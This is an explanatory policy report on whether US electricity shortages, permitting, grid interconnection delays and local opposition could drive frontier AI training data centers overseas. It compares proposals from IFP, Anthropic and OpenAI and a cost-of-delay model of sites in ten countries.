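# Energy, permitting and data-center siting as reasons for AI training to move abroad

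## Why does the location of AI training depend on electricity and permits?

AI companies train their most capable models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips, and the biggest now use as much electricity as a city. Several think tanks and AI companies argue that the next generation of data centers may be built abroad because getting power and permits in the United States takes too long. By their reasoning, this could happen even if the country had no AI safety rules.

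### Siting rules and safety rules

Siting rules, such as zoning, environmental review and grid-connection requirements, govern where a company may build a data center and how it may get electricity. AI safety rules govern the model, and might require developers to test it for dangerous abilities, report the results, or obtain a license before release. American siting rules mostly don't depend on what the chips will compute. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a review from the last days of the Biden administration, noted that the federal government does not expressly regulate AI data centers. Any federal approvals a data center needs fall under general statutes such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

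Anyone who blames safety rules for an overseas data center has to show that it would have been built at home without them. If a company picks Abu Dhabi because it can switch its chips on a year sooner there, repealing a testing requirement in Washington will not bring the project back, while a faster grid connection might. A company that builds abroad avoids American zoning boards and grid queues, but it does not necessarily escape a testing rule, because legislators can apply such a rule to the developer, or to the market where it sells the model, wherever the chips are.

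The usual terms make it easy to confuse rules on where data centers can be built with rules on AI itself. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists "permissive siting regulation" among the attractions of the Gulf, which a hurried reader could mistake for lax AI law. The phrase "compute haven", for a country that attracts AI computing through lighter rules or easier conditions, can be misread in the same way.

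### Why training needs so much power in one place

Training is the computation that produces a model. Large numbers of linked chips process vast quantities of data and adjust the model's internal values. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Inference often benefits from sites near users, because distance delays each reply. No users are waiting for replies during training, so a developer can train a model in a desert and then copy the finished files to wherever the customers are.

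Training needs many chips close together. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, explains that companies trained the largest models mainly inside single data centers, with the chips physically linked to speed up the computation. Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day, can go wherever there is power, but it needs a great deal of power at one site.

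By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts (MW), according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site at about 824 MW in November 2026, enough for about 410,000 chips of that type.

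Those 824 MW power only the computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sites through satellite images and permit filings, accounts for cooling and other overheads by multiplying the hardware's power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. By this method, Abilene would need roughly 990 to 1,150 MW at full load, or about one gigawatt (GW), the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

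A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW for computing alone. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 5 GW sites that some developers forecast for 2028 would each hold around two million GB200s.

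A data center also needs electricity at all hours because its chips are too expensive to leave idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's capital cost, and a New Street Research estimate that the equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as the data center spends on electricity. Owners replace chips every three to six years, and most of the loss in value comes with age, whether or not the chips run.

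If we count only those two costs, at seven units for equipment and one for power, a site that runs all year pays eight units for a year's computing. A site that runs half the hours pays 7.5 units for half the computing, so each calculation costs nearly twice as much. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the full-year bill only from eight units to nine. An owner will therefore pay a lot for firm power, which is electricity available at all hours. Wind and solar cannot provide it without storage. Steadiness within the hour matters too. An AI data center's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so operators are adding batteries.

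### What companies must build and officials must approve

A training site consists of up to three construction projects: the data center, the power plants that supply it, and the transmission lines between them. Data centers are fairly quick to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Anthropic likewise allowed up to two years for a gigawatt-scale facility. Some gas and geothermal plants take at least that long to build once they have their permits. The site also needs three kinds of approval: permits, transmission approvals and interconnection.

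Data centers need land-use and environmental **permits**, and federal, state and local authorities can each require both kinds. Anthropic singled out state and local zoning as especially onerous. Zoning approval can take years, and the time varies too much by region for a single figure to be useful. Some counties have stopped approving data centers, and Brookings reports that bills for statewide moratoria are advancing in several states with bipartisan support. A developer building near federally protected wetlands also needs a Clean Water Act permit, which takes about a year and a half to two years.

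The permit that gets the most attention is review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. For energy projects the usual trigger is federal or tribal land, or a federal grant or loan. A privately financed data center on private land may never meet it, though the power line that feeds the site may. Review comes at three levels:

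- A categorical exclusion, for types of action that normally do no significant harm, takes days or weeks.
- An environmental assessment has a legal limit of one year.
- A full environmental impact statement has a limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex cases.

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91% ended in a categorical exclusion. That figure is weak evidence that a gigawatt project would get one, because the count includes research grants and administrative tasks, and larger solar projects tended to get heavier reviews than smaller ones. Full environmental impact statements for low-carbon energy and grid projects took a median of 33 months.

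Other figures look inconsistent with the White House assessment's four years, mostly because they measure different things. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements that agencies finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. That median covers every kind of federal project and counts only the time to the final statement, which comes before the agency's decision. The White House figure appears to be a mean, which a few very long cases pull upward. When the time to the decision is included, the council's mean for 2021 to 2024 was 3.8 years and its median was 2.5.

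Most of the reviews behind these numbers began under older rules. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since January 2025, and an emergency procedure at the Interior Department that can clear energy projects in under 28 days.

**Transmission approvals** come mainly from state utility commissions. The White House estimated that new lines for a poorly connected site take four years on average, while Anthropic cited an average of more than ten years for new projects since 2005. Much of the gap is probably because Anthropic was referring particularly to long interstate lines, which need the consent of several states. A campus that needs only a short link to a nearby substation should take closer to four years.

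**Interconnection** is the approval and construction work needed to connect a power plant or a large electricity user to the grid. The grid operator studies what new equipment the connection would require and assigns the cost. In public debate, people often quote waiting times for power plants as if they applied to data centers. The median wait was 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for plants that started up in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). These medians cover only plants that reached operation. Of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, which cited data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

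Data centers usually wait less time to connect to the grid than power plants do. The wait is one to three years in most of the United States, about three in California, and up to seven in Northern Virginia, according to figures collected by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Regulators are trying to shorten these waits. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for connecting large users, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). The orders don't cover most of Texas, but the state's own regulator approved a process the same day for studying connection requests of 75 MW or more in batches, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*.

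Companies can generally pursue the main approvals at the same time, and interconnection, unlike the others, can continue during construction. The opening date therefore depends on the slowest sequence of steps, not the sum of all the durations. Suppose a site takes one year to permit and two years to build. A two-year wait for a grid connection would not delay it, but Northern Virginia's seven-year wait would leave the finished building without grid power for four years.

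Developers watch this total, the time to power, more closely than the price of electricity because a year's delay costs them more than doubling their power bill would. Some of the wait has little to do with permits. In North America, large transformers, which step voltage up and down, take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five.

### Power behind the meter

A developer facing a long grid queue can generate its own electricity at the data center, usually with gas turbines or engines, instead of waiting for a full grid connection. This is called behind-the-meter power because it is generated on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Elon Musk's xAI installed roughly 460 MW of turbines for its Colossus site in Tennessee, and Abilene used gas for part of its first phase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American developers need one to two years to procure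 such power, and that it can let a data center open a year or more sooner.

The main limit of on-site gas power is scale. On a grid, other plants cover when one fails, but an isolated site needs its own spare generators. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the load, so a 1 GW campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks, and the agency doubts that on-site gas is faster at large scale. Most operators treat it as a temporary supply until their grid connection arrives.

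On-site power plants still need air permits and, in most states, separate approval. They avoid the queue for a grid connection, but their developers face a shortage of gas turbines instead. They would face the same shortage abroad if they planned to burn gas there.

FERC has opened the way for data centers in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, to connect sooner if they have their own generation and accept interruptible grid service (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

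### Does training need one giant site?

Developers have begun to spread frontier training runs over several linked data centers, so a run may not need the single enormous site assumed so far. The White House noted in January 2025 that companies were already training some large models this way. Five 1 GW sites use as much electricity as one 5 GW site, but each needs a grid connection no larger than the biggest American sites already have. However, the developer needs five sets of permits and five places in a connection queue. The sites also need very fast data links, because the chips must keep combining their results and long-distance lines carry far less data than the cables inside a building.

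Epoch AI holds that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. But a campus's power rating is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, since operators can split a site among many jobs and customers. Training across several sites mainly weakens the claim that a country that can't supply 5 GW in one place must lose training to other countries. It could also let a developer add a foreign site to its American ones, though distance makes that harder.

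The other complication is that inference seems to be taking a growing share of computing, though sources disagree about how far this has gone. According to Brookings, the IEA wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had already "shifted decisively from training to inference", while the consultancy McKinsey, in December 2025, expected inference to overtake training only from 2027. In August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI judged the trend unclear, since strong demand for AI might also push companies to train bigger models. A newsletter commentary, *The IEA Weighs in*, agrees with the IEA and infers that most future data centers will be fairly modest and near cities, with remote gigawatt campuses as the exception.

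That conclusion may go too far. Training can keep growing even as its share of computing falls. If total computing triples while training drops from a half to a third of it, training still doubles, and the pressure for large sites grows with it. Some inference also doesn't need to run near users. Developers run a good deal of it for their own research, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours is barely affected by a fraction of a second's delay in reaching a distant data center. This kind of inference can be located where power is cheap and quickly available almost as freely as training can. But it splits easily across many sites, so it adds to total electricity demand without requiring any single site to be enormous.

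## What do IFP, Anthropic and OpenAI say will happen if the United States builds too slowly?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, has described in detail how a power shortage could push AI training overseas. Anthropic and OpenAI later published their own warnings about slow construction. All three want the government to speed up power and permits, but their concerns differ somewhat, and only some of their warnings are about companies moving abroad.

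### IFP's forecast

IFP opened its series in June 2024 with an overview, *Compute in America* (2024), which set the goals of building AI computing in the United States, developing new energy sources to run it, and protecting the resulting models from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, which came out in October 2024 and early 2025.

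Potter argued that power was "fast becoming the binding constraint" on data centers, and quoted an energy consultant who said construction took one to two years and the wait for power was "three years to none". Skeptics could reasonably point to the ten years after 2007, when American data centers' electricity use stayed about the same because operators became more efficient, even as worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Potter answered that much of the saving had come from cooling and other overheads, where the best sites had little left to cut, and that AI's growing demand for computing would probably outweigh the gains from better chips.

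In the second part, the Institute for Progress estimated that the computing used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold a year, and that the largest clusters of linked chips would need about 5 GW by 2030. Developers could delay some of this growth. Perfect use of the chips would shrink the cluster they need by a factor of 2.5, and training for 14 months instead of about three would shrink it by a factor of 4.4. (A developer planning a run longer than 14 months would do better to wait and start with newer chips.) Together, these savings would shrink the cluster by a factor of 11, which fivefold annual growth would offset in 18 months.

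AI data centers worldwide used around 10 GW in 2024, and Fist and Datta expected this to grow by more than 130 GW by 2030. They expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW, much of it solar and wind, and other industries would want a share. They concluded that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad. Reserving American power for training might not keep training in the United States, either. If training makes up half of the new demand, it needs 65 GW, more than twice the expected American growth.

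This conclusion relies on the high end of a wide range. Fist and Datta's five estimates of growth in world AI demand range from 60% to 330% of the growth in American power, or roughly 18 to 100 GW. Their headline figure of 130 GW is above that range, and they describe it as "more than" 130 GW in one place and "as much as" 130 GW in another. If AI took all 30 GW of new American power, most new capacity would have to go abroad only if world demand grew by more than 60 GW. If it grew by 18 GW, new American power could cover all of it. One of their inputs, however, seems too low. They give 40 million chips shipped in 2030, but 4.8 million in 2023, growing 50% a year, would reach about 82 million.

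Fist and Datta argued that companies were already looking abroad. They cited a plan for a 5 GW campus in Brazil, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42, and a $30 billion infrastructure fund that BlackRock was starting with an Emirati partner. These show interest, but none was an operating frontier training site. Fist and Datta attributed the Gulf's appeal to cheap fossil fuel and sovereign wealth funds that could pay for construction up front.

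They also conceded that the United States had strong advantages, including the leading AI, chip-design and cloud companies, the best data-center engineers, the world's largest natural gas production and promising geothermal resources. A company that builds abroad risks losing access to chips if Washington tightens its export controls, and its models are easier to steal. Most of the big data-center builders had also promised to decarbonize by 2030, and Gulf gas would not help them do that.

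### Special Compute Zones

In the last part of the series, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. Likely sites include federal land, existing nuclear plants, retiring coal plants and areas suited to geothermal power. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits. It would also give data centers priority for scarce gas turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense.

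In return, companies in the zones would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers. For example, they would meet the Defense Department's strictest cybersecurity standard for contractors, accept background checks on staff, and let the government try to break in. Fist and Datta see weak security as a market failure, because a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind. Getting power faster would make the spending worthwhile. The Institute for Progress (2025) proposed the same exchange of lighter siting rules for heavier security rules to the White House that March.

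The zones should also reduce what IFP calls the cost of uncertainty. Investors who can't tell when a project will get its permits demand a higher return or stay away. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) blamed much of the delay on the threat of lawsuits, which leads agencies to spend years making sure their reviews can withstand a legal challenge. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line in the Midwest entered its regulatory process in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but litigation delayed its completion until 2024.

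### Anthropic's 2026 deadline

In July 2025, Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, two years before IFP's date for clusters of that size. It assumed that a handful of American companies would need similar capacity, so four or five of them would together need 20 to 25 GW for frontier training. Inference would use at least about as much again, for a total of 40 to 50 GW.

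Anthropic's main figure, at least 50 GW for American AI by 2028, is based mainly on outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 56 GW in the United States. The RAND Corporation expected 117 GW worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-center power use, and the same share of 117 GW would be a little under 58 GW. The country would therefore need the 50 GW to keep roughly its present share of a fast-growing total. Anthropic and IFP agree on 5 GW, but Anthropic cites Fist and Datta as one of its sources for that number, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

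Construction can take up to two years, so a site that opens in 2028 needs nearly all its approvals by 2026. Anthropic sketched a timetable of what it called targets, not forecasts. Agencies would choose federal sites by December 2025 and finish environmental reviews by June 2026, and developers would complete the data centers by early 2028.

Anthropic's main proposal was to let companies build on land owned by the Defense and Energy Departments, which would free them from state and local zoning. Building on federal land triggers NEPA review, but Anthropic considered this worthwhile because the federal government controls the pace of that review. Agencies could start with a "programmatic" review, which examines the typical effects of AI data centers before anyone has picked a site, and then reuse it for each project. For power lines, the Energy Department can become a partner in a project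 and approve it in place of state regulators. Anthropic suggested limiting this to short lines of several dozen miles.

Utilities would have to connect new power plants in two or three years instead of four to six, for instance by studying many applications together. As a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act. The executive branch could do all this without new powers from Congress.

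Anthropic rejected the view that the United States cannot build what it needs. It admitted that forecasts of AI's power demand vary widely and that some of its proposals would be costly or politically difficult. It said little about where training would go if those proposals failed. In the introduction, it asked whether America would "offshore the requisite infrastructure", but it then compared the United States at length with China, which it said brought more than 400 GW of generation online in 2024.

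### OpenAI's case at home and its offer abroad

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2025, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it" (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). He had just visited Abilene, which he described at the hearing as the future site of the world's largest AI training facility (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He also predicted that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy" (S&P Global). A month later, OpenAI asked a House working group for more gas, nuclear, renewable and geothermal power and faster permits for transmission lines (Nextgov, *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group*, 2025).

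OpenAI made its largest request on October 27, 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office. He proposed a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW that the United States added in 2024. China added 429 GW that year, and Lehane called the difference an "electron gap". The 100 GW was meant to cover AI, ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants. Lehane also asked for faster reviews under NEPA and the clean air and water laws, and for quicker grid connections for data centers that can use less power when supply is short.

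OpenAI's figure of 51 GW for one year is far higher than IFP's forecast of about 5 GW a year, probably because the two measure different things. OpenAI counts the maximum output of newly built plants, while IFP's numbers are consistent with growth in average generation. A solar farm adds far less to average generation than to maximum output, and 2024 was a record year for Chinese solar and wind. OpenAI's totals therefore overstate how much firm power either country gained.

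OpenAI was meanwhile offering to build abroad. In the same written testimony, Altman announced OpenAI for Countries, a program to help other governments build data centers. In exchange, those governments would invest in Stargate, the company's $500 billion American building program. OpenAI's September 2025 policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny*, likewise called for faster American permits and proposed an infrastructure alliance of friendly countries. The company has since pursued a site in the United Arab Emirates under OpenAI for Countries.

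OpenAI presents computing abroad as an extension of American influence, whereas IFP mostly presents it as a loss. These positions don't have to conflict, because foreign data centers could serve foreign users while training stays in Texas, and the host countries' money could help pay for American sites.

OpenAI also mixes siting rules with safety rules more than the other two do. At the Senate hearing, Altman said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Lehane's letter about electricity also proposes that companies that cooperate with the federal government's AI testing center be protected from state laws on frontier model safety. A government could refuse that request even if it accepted OpenAI's whole argument about power.

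### The steps of the argument

Put together, the case that slow building will drive training abroad has five steps, and the three organizations do not support them equally.

1. **Training the best models will take several gigawatts per run by 2028 to 2030.** IFP and Anthropic both say 5 GW. Anthropic has a single data center in mind, while IFP expected the cluster to spread over several campuses. OpenAI's main target is for the whole country's power supply, not for a training run.
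2. **The United States will not supply that power in time without a change of policy.** IFP puts most weight on the shortage of firm generation, and Anthropic on slow approvals. OpenAI compares the national rate of construction with China's.
3. **Other countries will.** IFP points to the Gulf and Brazil. Anthropic and OpenAI write mostly about China.
4. **American developers will go to those countries instead of waiting or making do at home.** IFP gives its examples of foreign deals. Anthropic and OpenAI hardly argue the point, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers independent support for the idea that speed weighs heavily in the choice of a site.
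5. **The country will be worse off as a result.** IFP expects the United States to lose economic gains, oversight of how companies develop powerful models, and protection against theft. Anthropic stresses national security and jobs.

The comparison with China gives little support to the claim that training will move abroad. American companies are not about to train their best models in China, so the danger they face from China's building speed is stronger Chinese rivals. That may be a good reason to build faster, but it is a different danger from an American company moving its own training to Abu Dhabi. Only IFP makes a sustained case that American companies could move their training abroad.

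IFP's own advice also counts against the fourth step. Fist and Datta thought the most practical way to build 5 GW clusters by 2030 was to generate power on site. If that works well enough, a developer facing a long grid queue in Virginia can buy turbines or move to Texas, and does not need to leave the country.

### Objections to the proposals

The companies would profit from the help they request. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* says of the executives at the May hearing, "They're very specific about what the government can do for them." OpenAI's requests include tax credits for AI data centers and loan guarantees for buying American chips, neither of which would speed up permitting. The warning about foreign competition is also convenient for a company that is arranging sites abroad. These interests are a reason to check whether each proposal would reduce the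 delay it is meant to address, but they don't make the forecasts wrong. IFP, which doesn't build data centers, reached similar conclusions before either company published these proposals, and its plan also asks the companies for something in return.

Demand may fall short of forecasts, which vary widely. Anthropic's survey includes a 2023 forecast of 14 to 19 GW for worldwide AI demand in 2028, and later forecasts of 80 and 117 GW. Fist and Datta quote predictions for 2030 that range from 2.5% to 25% of American electricity. A speaker on a 2025 Brookings podcast expected all data centers to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

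Overbuilding would be expensive because a gas plant can take close to 20 years to pay for itself, far longer than the chips it powers will last. Anthropic proposed loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment partly because these manufacturers fear that AI's power needs "might flag". The guarantees would shift some of that risk to taxpayers. IFP argues that the government should carry part of the cost when it wants companies to take risks faster than they otherwise would.

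Households may pay more for electricity. Senator John Curtis of Utah raised the issue with Altman at the hearing, according to his office's *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*. Data centers can raise bills because utilities spread the cost of new lines and substations over all their customers, and because extra demand pushes up the price of power. In 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to try to bring new generation online to match their use. Until that generation exists, it promised to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and to cover the increase.

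The first promise is easy to check, since a utility knows what a substation cost. The second depends on estimating what prices would have been without the data center, and experts could reasonably reach very different estimates. The pledge applies to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. Where it leases space in existing data centers, the company says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. OpenAI has made a looser commitment to be a "net contributor" to the regions where it operates, partly by cutting its consumption at peak times.

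IFP and OpenAI both want data centers to have priority for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act. Priority alone doesn't produce more turbines, so until factories expand, utilities that need them to serve everyone else would wait longer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises don't cover that delay.

Environmental groups and local residents could lose much of their power to stop or change a project. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview about the series, Datta denied that the aim was "getting out of environmental rules". He said the idea was to streamline procedures and limit lawsuits, and that agencies might still carry out reviews. That fairly describes IFP's proposed NEPA exclusions, which leave laws such as the Clean Water Act in force, but not some of the other tools in IFP's playbook. Fist and Datta suggest that the government might waive NEPA altogether for some projects,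 override state and local zoning, exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act, and classify reviews so that opponents lack the details they need to sue.

Anthropic's plan is milder, but it also recommends building on federal land because local zoning boards have no authority there. Anthropic wants agencies to pick sites where construction would do little harm to nearby communities. Residents may still think they are getting a poor deal. A finished data center employs far fewer people than a car plant, as Fortune's *Inside today's AI data centers* (2026) notes, although the largest campuses may bring repeated rounds of construction work. Anthropic expects its current projects to create thousands of construction jobs but only hundreds of permanent ones.

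## Is the United States slow enough to drive training abroad?

Whether developers would leave the country or wait depends on how much waiting costs them. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated this cost using a financial model of the same hypothetical data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

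The data center uses 100 MW, holds GB200 chips and runs for twelve years. A big cloud company pays for it from its own cash. The results average a case in which the owner runs the site on gas until the grid connection arrives and a case in which the owner waits for the grid. The main output is the life-cycle value, the present value of the data center's earnings minus its costs over its life. For the American site, it is roughly $10 billion.

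### What a year's delay costs

A one-year delay would cost the American site $543 million, or about 5.5% of its value. That is more than any of the price or tax changes that Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried:

| Change to the American data center | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
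| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Gas turbines double in price (on-site gas case only) | $168 million |

The $543 million is much less than a year's revenue at full capacity, which would be more than $2 billion, or nearly $200 million a month. The figure is smaller because the model treats that revenue as delayed rather than lost. A data center that opens in 2029 instead of 2028 still runs for twelve years, and its owner also pays for the chips a year later. The owner loses a year's return on the value of the project. The model discounts future money at about 6% a year, so $10 billion a year from now is worth about $9.43 billion today. The difference of about $570 million is close to the model's figure.

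The cost of delay is probably higher for a company racing to build the best model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with more computing sooner can train stronger models, win more customers and build better tools for its next round of research. Discounting doesn't capture the loss of that lead. Delay also costs more when a developer has borrowed the money, because interest accrues and lenders may renegotiate or pull out.

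The model's estimates are less reliable when delays differ by only a few months. In the model, a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a twelve-month delay, which makes little economic sense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the model counts cash year by year, so one more month of delay can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year and make the project look better.

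### How the countries rank

A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to the first running chips in the UAE, and about 24 in the United States. Most of the other countries take two to three years, but South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42. Ranking the countries by value gives roughly the same order as ranking them by speed, with the UAE first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany last.

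The order near the top changes easily. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would come first. If they slowed by a year, it would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. American delay would therefore also help some countries outside the Gulf, including two close allies, Finland and Canada. The baseline also leaves out the war with Iran, and even a short war puts the UAE slightly behind the United States in the model.

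Speed doesn't seem to explain all of the UAE's 3.5% advantage. If a three-month delay costs $178 million, the UAE's two-month head start is worth about $120 million, or a third of that advantage. Taxes or other costs presumably make up the rest, and faster American permits would not change those.

The Emirati lead is also small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the data center's value by 8.5%, so an American site that earned about 2% more than an Emirati one would be worth as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed equal revenue everywhere. When they checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most of the ten countries were within a 10% band.

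Three other limits matter for frontier training:

- A 100 MW site is less than a tenth of the size of the largest American ones. Big sites have more trouble finding power, so the model may understate the delays they face.
- The American figure assumes a favorable state, "Texas rather than Massachusetts" in the study's example.
- The clock starts only when a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power. Site selection, zoning and early planning are left out because developers rarely publish how long they take.

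The last of these is the most serious here, because much of the delay that IFP and Anthropic complain about happens before the period the model covers. The model is good evidence that delay is expensive, but much weaker evidence that the United States is only two months slower than the UAE.

### How burdensome would a safety rule have to be?

By the same figures, an AI safety rule that applied only in the United States would matter about as much as the UAE's advantage if it cost the 100 MW site $350 million over its life or delayed its opening by about six months. The UAE's 3.5% advantage on $10 billion is $350 million, almost exactly the model's figure for a six-month American delay. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes the baseline is accurate.

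Spread evenly over twelve years at the same 6% rate, $350 million is about $42 million a year. If these figures scale in proportion to capacity, a 1 GW site would have to face costs of about $420 million a year, enough to employ more than 800 safety staff at $500,000 each. Ordinary testing and reporting rules seem unlikely to cost that much. The cost of testing an AI model and reporting the results depends mostly on the model and hardly at all on how many megawatts are used to train it, and a developer with several large sites would spread that cost over all of them.

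A rule that makes a developer wait, such as a license required before a data center can operate, would act like one more slow permit. Six months of waiting would cancel out the American site's position, just as a grid queue would. In the model, a late project also buys its chips late. If officials instead held up a fully equipped site, the chips would lose value while they sat idle, and about two months of lost revenue would match the UAE's whole advantage.

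Requiring a license to release a model would do less damage, since the data center could run other jobs while the developer waited. If the rule applied to developers wherever they trained, moving training to Abu Dhabi would not avoid the wait.

### How fast the United States has built

The United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, compared with 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The largest American technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

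These totals partly reflect decisions made before the power shortage became severe, so the speed of recent projects is a better test. Texas officials issued the first permit for on-site gas turbines in Abilene within two weeks of the application, and the first phase was running 13 to 16 months after work began (the study gives both figures). In New Carlisle, construction proceeded during air permitting, and nearly 500 MW was online within 18 months. Both projects were faster than the UAE's typical 22 months, at a larger scale. By contrast, the American company Colt began operating a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

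On-site gas explains part of this speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's. About 30% of planned American data centers are expected to use on-site power, according to the research firm Cleanview.

Some commentators argue that on-site power will solve most of the industry's problem, but it is hard to scale up to several gigawatts. There are other ways to find power without waiting for a new plant and a new line:

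- Grids have spare capacity except at peak times. If data centers could cut their demand just 1% of the time, the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 GW of new ones, according to the International Energy Agency. Anthropic's target for American AI was 50 GW by 2028.
- Texas lets power plants connect before every grid upgrade is finished, and limits their output when lines are full. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the country.
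- The United States added nearly 40 GW of solar capacity in 2024. Solar farms with batteries may be able to compete with gas turbines in the Southwest, although they need a lot of land. One solar developer told the Carnegie researchers that permits were its biggest obstacle.

The queue is also shorter than it looks. Industry insiders report that developers drop two-thirds of their requests for data-center power when they have to pay to keep their place.

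Anthropic expected to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. In November 2026, New Carlisle, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, had roughly 1.25 GW, including cooling and other overheads. The largest site at the end of 2027 would have to be 60% bigger than that to reach 2 GW. This looks achievable, since Abilene's computing power roughly quadrupled between December 2025 and November 2026.

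The 2028 figure is harder to meet. A site the size of New Carlisle would have to grow fourfold in about two years, adding about twice as much power each year as Abilene did in 2026. That pace is possible, but no American site has yet grown that fast. If the country misses the target, developers may still keep training in the United States by linking several smaller sites.

### Local opposition

The biggest new threat to this record is political opposition to data centers. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports a Heatmap News poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. A Pew Research Center survey in September found that about three in five were unwilling to have a new one in their community.

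Opponents have already slowed a good deal of construction. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 106 data centers that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). Developers had planned to invest about $198 billion in them. The count doesn't separate canceled projects from delayed ones, some of which will still open.

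In the November midterms, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. More local votes are due through early 2027. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing development or restricting it, for instance by requiring renewable energy.

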